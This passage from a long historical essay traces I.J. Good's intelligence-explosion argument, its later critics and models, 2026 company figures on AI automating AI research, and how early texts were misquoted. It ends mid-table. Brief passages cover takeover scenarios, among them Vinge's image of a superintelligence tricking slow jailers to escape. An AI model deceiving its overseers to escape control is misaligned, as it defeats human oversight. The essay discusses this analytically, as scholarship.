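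He gave no calculation for this, and in 1962 he had put the extra cost of going from a baby to a baby Newton at only a small percentage. The guess would be reasonable if intelligence depended mainly on the number of parts, since a machine can be enlarged in ways that a human head can't. It seems less reasonable if each further improvement needs several times as much computing as the one before. Bowden's objection is also weak for a reason Good didn't give, which is that once people have trained a program as capable as a good engineer, they can copy it.

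Good also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might instead make people redundant. He reckoned that simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each might cost $100 billion, and he doubted that anybody would provide more than about £100 million before seeing the machine work.

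### Survival and extinction

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good hardly defended this claim. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with "those that have been created by microbes and men". Barrat connects the claim with the nuclear arms race and with Good's experience of machines that had helped win a war. This interpretation is plausible but goes beyond what Good wrote in the paper.

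Even if humanity faced dangers that only better thinking could remove, people deciding whether to build the machine early would have to compare those dangers with the danger from the machine, and ask whether a delay would make it safer. In a 1958 lecture, Good had favoured a longer transition so that people could adapt, which is hard to reconcile with a call for early construction.

Good later changed his mind. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he supplied a biographical note, written in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In the note, he quoted the opening sentence of the paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people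 to lemmings.

Good changed his mind about whether the explosion would benefit people, but nothing Barrat quotes from the note suggests that he had stopped expecting one. His earlier proviso concerned the machine's character, but his new reason is political, since a country that fears its rivals may build the machine before it knows how to keep it docile.

### How the dates moved

Good revised his forecast at least once more after the 1965 paper, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). That article classified computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the article's date for the ultraintelligent machine as "c. 1994 ± 10".

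| Text | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture of December 1958, printed in 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | About 1978, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| Essay of 1962 | Machines that bring explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Paper of 1965, drafted in 1963 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not within the century | Before 2001 |
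| Article of 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, with a range of 1984 to 2004 |
| Biographical note of 1998 | Machines that people can't prevent from taking over | No date in the passage Barrat quotes |

In the lecture, Good's 20-year forecast assumed that somebody would build the brain within the next century, which he considered only "odds on". The forecast was for a "really useful" brain rather than an ultraintelligent one, but he must have expected the two to arrive at nearly the same time, because he thought no brain would be useful until it was near the critical size.

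Good's 1965 forecast that the machine would probably exist by 2000 is consistent with his 1962 best guess of 1978, though it sounds more cautious. The clearest delay came between 1962 and 1970, when his central estimate moved from 1978 to 1994 and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

Good made these guesses during what Muehlhauser considers the peak of exaggerated hopes for AI, between 1956 and 1973. Muehlhauser also quotes a less optimistic view from Claude Shannon, who in 1963 thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon was particularly doubtful about simulating nerve cells, Good's preferred method, and expected no spectacular results from it within ten or twenty years.

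According to the abstract of his 1970 article, Good also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries.

### What Good guessed about the design

Good was better at predicting the machine's design than its arrival date. In his 1965 paper, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel. Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks running on chips that perform huge numbers of operations in parallel.

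He also expected the machine to be very good with language. It would need language so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and later to teach the instructor. It would also translate, and perhaps produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". He thought ordinary language, or something like it, might be essential to scientific imagination in a way that formal logic was not.

Good's most perceptive guess was that engineers wouldn't have to solve all the problems of meaning first, because a neural network might pick up meaning from experience, much as a child does. Language models have done something like this, since nobody gave them a definition of each word. In 1962 Good had also suggested that people could program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required a grasp of meaning. Large language models have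 greatly improved both at about the same time.

Good was only partly right about training. He expected the machine to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, but language models first learn mainly by predicting text, and developers use reinforcement afterwards to shape their behaviour and improve their reasoning. Under his proposed rule, a connection between two artificial neurons would have a small chance of growing stronger each time the machine used it successfully, and a small chance of weakening if it went unused. Today's methods instead calculate how each connection should change to reduce the error.

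Several of Good's guesses about hardware were wrong. He suggested that each artificial neuron might contain a tiny radio, with two neurons connected if their radios were tuned to nearly the same frequency. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, a speed that commercial processors reached around 2000. These mistakes didn't affect his main point, that a machine would need to do many things at once to match the brain's ability to recall what it knows.

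A machine built roughly as Good described may not set off an intelligence explosion. His guesses about neural networks and language are of some use in working out how to build a capable machine, but they provide very little evidence about how quickly one machine could improve on another.

### Gains that shrink, stay level or grow

Suppose engineers build a machine with an ability of 1, and it designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. The table shows ten generations of machines under three assumptions. The percentage gain halves with each generation in one column (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), stays at 10 per cent in another, and doubles in the last.

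| Generation | Gains halve | Gains stay at 10% | Gains double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 8.65 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | about 5 million |

All three chains satisfy Good's third step, because every machine designs a better one. But when the gains halve with each generation, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion therefore requires not only that each machine can design a better one, but also that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

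The table doesn't show how long each generation takes. With steady gains of 10 per cent, it takes 25 generations to get a machine ten times as good as the first. That would take under six months if each generation took a week, but 125 years if each took five years, which few people would call an explosion.

A better designer may also work faster. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes less time in proportion to the ability of the machine designing it. The second then takes 0.91 years, the third 0.83 and so on, and the total never exceeds 11 years, however many generations there are. The machines become ten times as good in about ten years and pass every higher level in the eleventh, so their ability would become infinite on a definite date, like the population in the formula of 1960. In both cases, something would have to stop the growth before then. For machines,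 chips can't switch infinitely fast, and factories take time to build.

"Ten per cent better" is also vaguer than it looks in the table. Engineers can measure how much computing a program needs or how many test questions it gets right, but they have no accepted scale for how much cleverer one mind is than another. The same machines might show shrinking gains on one test and steady gains on another.

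### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument with the missing steps put in. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

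1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line has the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. For example, war might stop the research, or people and machines might decide not to continue. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if events move more slowly than Good imagined.

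Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents who put more effort into it don't get more intelligent children. Faster computers, better programs and longer training are more promising. This is a better reply to Bowden than Good's guess about double the cost, because it explains why making a mind in a machine might lead further than having a child. The argument still depends on how people reach AI. If they copied a human brain neuron by neuron without understanding it, they might be able to speed the copy up but not know how to make it think better.

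The third premise rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each gain in the table stays at 10 per cent. Chalmers saw that a critic could deny it and argue that the gains shrink, for example from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5. He didn't think anyone had shown that returns diminish in this way, but he had no measurements to show that they don't.

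### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. They predict that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it far exceeds human intelligence. Thorstad considers this a very strong claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

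One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If writing and analysis take 90 per cent of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the rest, a machine that did the writing and analysis instantly would make the project only ten times faster, however clever it was. Designing a new AI system takes ideas, computing, data and tests, and a shortage of any one of them can hold up the rest.

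Thorstad also points out that performance has not grown as fast as computing power. The computing power available to chess programs has grown exponentially, but their ratings have risen by roughly the same amount with each doubling. On this measure, accelerating improvements in hardware may still bring only modest improvements in ability. Chess ratings are an odd scale for intelligence, though. A steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent at every step, so the objection depends partly on the choice of scale.

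The point about ideas damages Good's argument most, because it gives a specific reason why a cleverer designer might make slower progress. But Moore's law also shows that progress can stay exponential if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In an intelligence explosion, progress itself would produce the extra researchers, whereas chip companies had to hire them.

### Replies from research on automating AI

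Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), turned Good's argument into an empirical question. They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same. The answer depends mostly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

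In a simple version of the model, A is the efficiency of the software and K is all the research done up to now:

A = K^r

If AI systems do the research, better software means more research every year, so K grows at a rate proportional to A:

dK/dt = K^r

When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and if the first took a year, under the equation all the later ones would happen within about eight more years. When r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, about 35 per cent longer if r = 0.7.

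This answers Thorstad's point about ideas only if r is above 1. In that case each improvement still takes more research than the last, but the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at about 1.2, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 possible. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would produce more than ten. These are informed guesses, and the range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

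The bottleneck objection is harder to dismiss. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a million automated researchers without chips for experiments might get little done. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied spending on staff and computing at four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing as a quantity that companies could buy, extra research labour seemed able to replace it, which favours an explosion. When they also allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to work on the best models, labour seemed hardly able to replace computing at all, which counts against one. Data from four companies over ten years can't show which result is right.

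### AI doing AI research in 2026

Two companies have since published figures on how much of this research their systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate.

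This is a very fast change, and machines now help to design their successors, as Good imagined. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of the total time, and Claude did its part instantly, the whole effort would still go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would have to do the other 74 per cent. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because researchers may take on projects they would once have skipped. It could also be smaller if people must spend much of their time checking Claude's work. The share also can't keep growing as it did between February and August, since it can't pass 100 per cent.

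In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

The unevenness matters because research projects consist of many tasks. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and an agent had an independent 46 per cent chance at each, it would finish the whole project without help about once in 2,400 attempts. In practice, people catch mistakes and the agents try again, so a team of people and machines would succeed far more often. The calculation shows how much the people still contribute. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so a rise in the success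 rate may partly reflect better choices.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The agents' work therefore takes a good deal of computing that the company could otherwise use for experiments. This competition for chips could hold r down or make it irrelevant.

Both sets of figures show AI systems taking over research work within months, as one would expect at the start of the explosion Good described. The figures would look much the same if the systems were taking over the easier work first and returns were about to fall. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to know whether each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes less time than the last while the supply of chips and human researchers stays the same. Neither Claude's share of the work nor the agents'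 success rate measures that.

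## How separate remarks came to be read as one forecast

A reader in the mid-1960s would have struggled to assemble the story people now tell about Turing, von Neumann and Good, because their remarks had reached different audiences and some were not yet in print.

### Who could read the texts

Turing's 1950 paper was the easiest to find. The philosophy journal *Mind* published it, and in 1956 the popular anthology *The World of Mathematics* reprinted it as "Can a Machine Think?" Turing wrote that he hoped machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He also discussed the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. He did not say in the paper that machines would take control.

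Turing said that in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture of about 1951. No journal printed it until *Philosophia Mathematica* did in 1996, but his mother, Sara, had included the text in her 1959 biography of him. According to Copeland's notes in his edition of Turing, the text fills pages 128 to 134 of the biography and contains some errors, and Copeland published a corrected version in 1999. Readers could therefore find the lecture from 1959 onwards, but only in a biography of a man whose wartime work was still secret. King's College also holds a typescript, which archivists left out of their catalogues of 1977 and 1985.

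The BBC repeated Turing's radio talk of May 1951 on 3 July, as his mother recalled in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*. Listeners had no easy way to look up the talk afterwards.

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, where mathematicians would see it. The lecture in which von Neumann said that automata building automata could become "explosive" wasn't published until 1966, so Good couldn't have read it when he also predicted an explosion in 1958, though he might have heard about it. Good's 1965 paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists.

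### Two accounts from 1964

At least one person cited Good's paper before it was published. In *Time Is*, a talk to a military electronics conference in September 1964, Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency discussed what a thinking machine would need. He credited Good with the idea that a machine able to learn without limit would be "the last invention man will ever have to make". His bibliography lists a May 1963 paper by Good on the economical construction of an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine", evidently a draft of the 1965 paper under another title.

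Campaigne applied Good's phrase to unlimited learning. He did not include the condition that the machine be docile, which Good may not yet have added to the draft. Campaigne did not seem worried. He thought that if people could build a thinking machine, they had to do it as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest. He also said that Turing had defined intelligence as the ability to imitate a man, which is a stronger claim than Turing made.

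Two weeks later, *Fortune* published *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a long article by Gilbert Burck. It names none of the three men, though *Fortune* had published von Neumann's essay on surviving technology nine years earlier. Burck traced the fear of machines to Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thought people were now afraid of losing their jobs, becoming inferior to computers, and leaving moral and social decisions to them.

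Burck relied heavily on Samuel, who wrote the draughts program. Samuel expected that programs would one day tell a machine how to design and build "a second and more powerful machine". This is the central step in Good's argument, but Samuel drew the opposite conclusion, that people would stay ahead of the machines, because they would first need even greater understanding to show a machine how to do this. Researchers were evidently discussing machines that design better machines without treating the idea as Good's or expecting an intelligence explosion.

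### Good and the computer in *2001*

Far more people saw Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL, a spaceship's computer, turns against the crew. On 22 September 1965 Kubrick sent a colleague a memo asking for a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. According to BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, he wanted someone forward-looking and asked whether IBM could supply someone from England. Good was a natural choice because he lived in England and had lectured at IBM. A photograph shows him on the set.

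According to an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, apparently from the Smithsonian's air and space museum, HAL was Good's idea, and Kubrick and his co-writer Arthur C. Clarke probably had little to do with it. This is hard to believe. Kubrick also consulted IBM, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described advising him in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*. Abrams, a film scholar, found that Kubrick seemed to take more care over HAL than over the human characters and described the computer in a note as a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure".

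The film also leaves out Good's main idea, the intelligence explosion. HAL escapes human control but never designs a better computer, so what audiences saw was closer to what Wiener had warned about.

### How Vinge joined von Neumann's word to Good's argument

Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In January 1983 he wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he later called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge said that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The passage mentions neither von Neumann nor Good.

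Vinge had a professional reason to care about this, because a novelist could no longer write realistically about an interstellar future if minds greater than ours arrived within a century. He suggested that any story set more than a hundred years ahead needed a nuclear war before then, to slow progress enough for the world to still be understandable.

Ten years later, Vinge made the full argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain through biology. He argued that such intelligence would speed up progress and create still greater intelligence in even less time. He compared this to the difference between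 animals, which mostly adapt by natural selection, and people, who can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster.

Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on the work of Good or von Neumann. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw computing power between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than people believed, which would mean that existing computers were as much as ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen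 if the minority was right.

Vernor Vinge was less precise about timing in conversation. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said that if his ideas were true, the singularity would happen within fifty years.

The 1993 essay quotes Ulam's sentence and then, one paragraph later, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge distinguished the two ideas, writing that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", which was the essential part for Vinge. But he also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", just after explaining that the words were Ulam's paraphrase. And he used an ellipsis to join Good's conditional claim and Good's forecast for the twentieth century into one quotation. Dozens of pages separate them in the original, and joining them makes the forecast seem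 to follow directly from the argument.

Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out given years of their own time. The argument is persuasive if the jailers act on what the prisoners tell them, since a clever prisoner could trick them, but less so if they don't, since extra time to think would not by itself unlock the door. Vinge also recognized that speed has limits, and doubted that a thousand years of thought would give a dog's mind any human insight.

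Vinge's distinctions were soon lost. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, credits Vinge with the idea but describes the singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. This description is much closer to Ulam's sentence than to what Vinge meant, and Stiegler wrote it four years before Vinge brought Ulam into the discussion. After 1993 the idea spread widely in fiction. *Locus*, a magazine about science fiction, called Vinge's essay "hugely influential among SF writers".

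### Moravec, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) came between Vinge's two pieces. Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does, partly from studies of the retina, and extrapolated the falling price of computers to predict when machines would match it. Ordinary engineering is enough for this kind of forecast to come true, without an intelligence explosion. Moravec's website hosts a copy of Vinge's essay, so he evidently thought it worth reading.

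The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to make the singularity famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity, a period of technological change so fast and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life, would come in 2045. Kurzweil thus made passing Turing's test a step toward the break in history that Ulam described, a connection that neither Turing nor Ulam had made. Others then merged the two events. In 2011 a *New Yorker* writer described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, although Kurzweil had put sixteen years between the two.

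Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to separate the ideas again. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) he distinguished Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion. He pointed out that the bolder versions of these ideas contradict each other. For example, if nobody can know anything about the world after a certain point, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves past it. Yudkowsky's own view was closest to Good's, though he has said he took up the subject as a teenager after reading Vinge.

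The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also careful. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he quoted Good's definition and argument, including the docility condition, and suggested that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials. He avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in so many senses. He also remarked that the pioneers of AI were confident machines would reach human level, but mostly hadn't considered what would happen if machines went beyond it.

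The computer scientist Stuart Russell has probably done more than anyone to introduce students and politicians to the early texts. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, the standard one in the field, quotes Good and then says that Vinge called the intelligence explosion the "technological singularity". This makes the two ideas sound the same, although Vinge's singularity could also come about through biology or through people linked to computers, with no machine designing another.

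Russell brought Turing into the debate about regulation in July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee about Turing's prediction that machines would take control. That November the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on breaking wartime codes. The location associated the summit with Turing, but the declaration governments signed there doesn't mention him.

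### Three later versions beside the originals

| Original | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958: one conversation was about ever faster technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching an essential singularity. | Kurzweil, 2005: von Neumann "was quoted as saying" that ever faster technology seems to be approaching one. | The conversation and the changes in how people live are gone. Ulam's summary has become von Neumann's own words. |
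| Good, 1965: if an ultraintelligent machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. It would be the last invention people need make, if it was docile enough. | Russell and three physicists, 2014: Good "realised" that superhuman machines could keep improving their design, setting off what Vinge called a singularity. | "Unquestionably" has softened to "could", but "realised" presents a speculation as a discovery. The docility condition is gone, and Vinge's word is new. |
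| Turing, about 1951: assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible. They would probably soon outstrip people, who should at some stage expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. | Russell, 2023: Turing warned in 1951 that once AI outstrips our "feeble powers", we should expect the machines to take control. | The opening assumption and the reference to Butler are gone. "Warned" is new. |

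Russell's version of Turing is the most faithful of the three. It keeps the condition that machines take control only once they have outstripped people, and Turing did expect that to happen. But "warned" overstates the lecture, since Turing proposed no action in it. Turing also referred his audience to a satirical novel for the details, which makes the lecture an awkward source for Russell's testimony to senators.

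Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek left out Good's condition in their 2014 newspaper article, but not to make the machine sound safe, since they discussed their own worries about control at length. Other writers have had less excuse for omitting it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* cuts Good's last sentence off after "the last invention that man need ever make" and puts a full stop there. The title also credits him with a concept that he didn't name and that Vinge defined differently.

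The meaning of "last invention" has also changed. Good meant that people would not *need* to invent anything more because the machine would do it for them. The title of Barrat's 2013 book, *Our Final Invention*, and its subtitle about the end of the human era suggest that people won't be able to invent anything more.

Ulam's sentence has been reported the least accurately. *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, by the computer scientist Robert Smith, pointed out that a Forbes article presented it as a direct quotation from von Neumann in 1958. Von Neumann had died the year before. Forbes also cut the opening words, "One conversation centered on", which would have shown readers that someone else was reporting the conversation. David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, dated von Neumann's idea of rapid and unintelligible progress to the 1940s. Ulam gave no date for the conversation,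 so Orban may be right by chance, but he may also have confused it with von Neumann's lectures on automata in 1948 and 1949.

Most of these changes make the authors sound more certain or more alike. Someone who reads only the later versions will think that von Neumann announced the singularity, Good explained how it would happen, and Turing warned about the result.

### Founders or rediscovered ancestors

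Barrat considers Good's intelligence explosion the first major idea in the series that led to the singularity. On this view, later writers inherited a tradition that the early authors founded. Alternatively, Vinge and others may have developed similar ideas independently and looked for predecessors afterwards.

Vinge's account mostly supports the view that writers reached the idea independently. He told *Locus* in 2001 that he had "tried to look at precursors" in his essay for NASA, which he wrote a decade after he began using the word "singularity". In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper. He thought that people who considered technical progress in the late twentieth century ran into the problem "for the most part independently". His first American sale, a story published in 1966, was already about raising intelligence by technical means.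 Samuel also made part of Good's argument in *Fortune* in 1964, without mentioning Good.

Vinge may have absorbed more of Good's thinking than he remembered. He wrote in the notes to the original version of his 1993 essay that he clearly recalled hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find where Good had published it. If one of Good's ideas about superior beings had reached him by word of mouth, the idea of an intelligence explosion might have too. A 2001 New York Times profile reported that Vinge insisted much of his work was highly derivative. The profile also described him as scrupulous about crediting others, so the fact that he cited Good in 1993 does not show that he had learned from Good before 1983. A letter or notebook from before 1982 that mentioned Good's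 1965 paper would be much better evidence.

The case for a founding tradition is stronger if it rests on Good's words rather than on what inspired Vinge. Campaigne cited Good in 1964, and Vinge, Russell, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did so later. "Intelligence explosion" is still the usual name for the process, and people who now try to measure whether it could happen are working on a problem that Good stated. The citations show that the writers who cited him used his statement of the problem, but not that they would have missed it without him.

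Turing may have influenced Good directly, in conversations that left few documents. They discussed chess-playing machines while working on the wartime codes, years before either published on the subject. Such influence would explain why both later wrote about machines overtaking people, but not Good's idea of a machine that designs its successor, which Turing never described.

The case for von Neumann as a founder is much weaker. His sentence seems to have entered discussions of AI through Vinge, who was already using the word "singularity" with a different meaning. Turing's lecture saying that machines would take control had been in print since 1959, but publication alone does not show that it influenced anyone. Russell says in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that he had seen *2001* and many episodes of *Star Trek* when he was young, and that runaway machine intelligence had been familiar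 in popular culture "for donkey's years". He was still a technological optimist and knew the idea well before it worried him, so meeting it early, in Turing or on screen, was evidently not enough to cause concern.

The best-known recent warnings about AI hardly use the early texts. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Its notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, but nothing by Turing, von Neumann or Good. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023 and the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence don't name these three either. Any influence the early texts had on these documents probably came through later books. Bostrom and Russell both quote Good, so signatories who had read their books would have known his argument even if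 they had never seen his 1965 paper.

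## Dated promises, disappointment and the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s

While Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines, the founders of AI were making promises that were easier to check. They named particular tasks, such as winning the world chess championship, and often expected success within ten or twenty years. Most of these promises failed, but their failure was not the main cause of the *AI winters*, periods of reduced funding and interest in AI, chiefly in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. Many accounts blame the failed promises, but the timing of the cuts does not fit that explanation.

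### How a promise becomes a requirement

An AI winter is the second half of an *expectation cycle*, in which confidence, funding and attention rise, and disappointment and cuts follow. Other technologies go through such cycles too, and the scholars who study them call their field the sociology of expectations, as Borup, Brown and colleagues did in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006).

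Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied a research project at the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. He argued that promises turn into requirements. Applied to AI, the process would go like this:

1. Researchers say that machines will soon do something valuable.
2. The promise attracts money, and for a while it protects the researchers from demands for useful results.
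3. Sponsors and researchers begin to treat the promised result as something the field has to deliver.
4. Sponsors judge the field by that result, and cut their support if it doesn't arrive.

Sociologists call expectations "performative", meaning that a picture of the future can change what people do now. Nerlich (2017) gives the example of investments that help bring about the imagined future. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Nik Brown and Mike Michael argued that this matters most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can show that it is useful. AI was in that position until about 1980.

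Even when a funding cut followed a failed promise, one needs further evidence to show that the sponsors had relied on the promise and withdrew their money because it failed.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation in early 1955 about a summer seminar at Dartmouth College, and a director at the foundation was unsure whether it would pay for such a visionary project. That August, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM completed *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955).

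"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. The study would start from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought "a significant advance" was possible on one or more of these problems if the right scientists spent a summer on them.

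The conjecture is about what is possible, and the only forecast is the modest one in the last sentence. The organisers listed self-improvement as a topic three years before Good's IBM lecture, but said only that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself in some way and that the idea deserved study. Like Turing, they believed the main obstacle was writing the programs, not the capacity of the computers.

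Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, classify the Dartmouth proposal as a plan and find the full text less overconfident than its reputation suggests. Computers were already doing calculations that had required great skill, and nobody had good reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. They still judge its predictions "very wrong", because every task it listed proved far more difficult than the organisers supposed. That is a fair judgment of the organisers' hopes, since McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought. But it is too severe a judgment of the written prediction, which required progress on only one of the problems.

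### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made much bolder claims two years later. With Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, he had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. On 14 November 1957 he addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to help run businesses and armed forces. He had prepared the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

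Simon told the diners that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date. He also made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the fourth.

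| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
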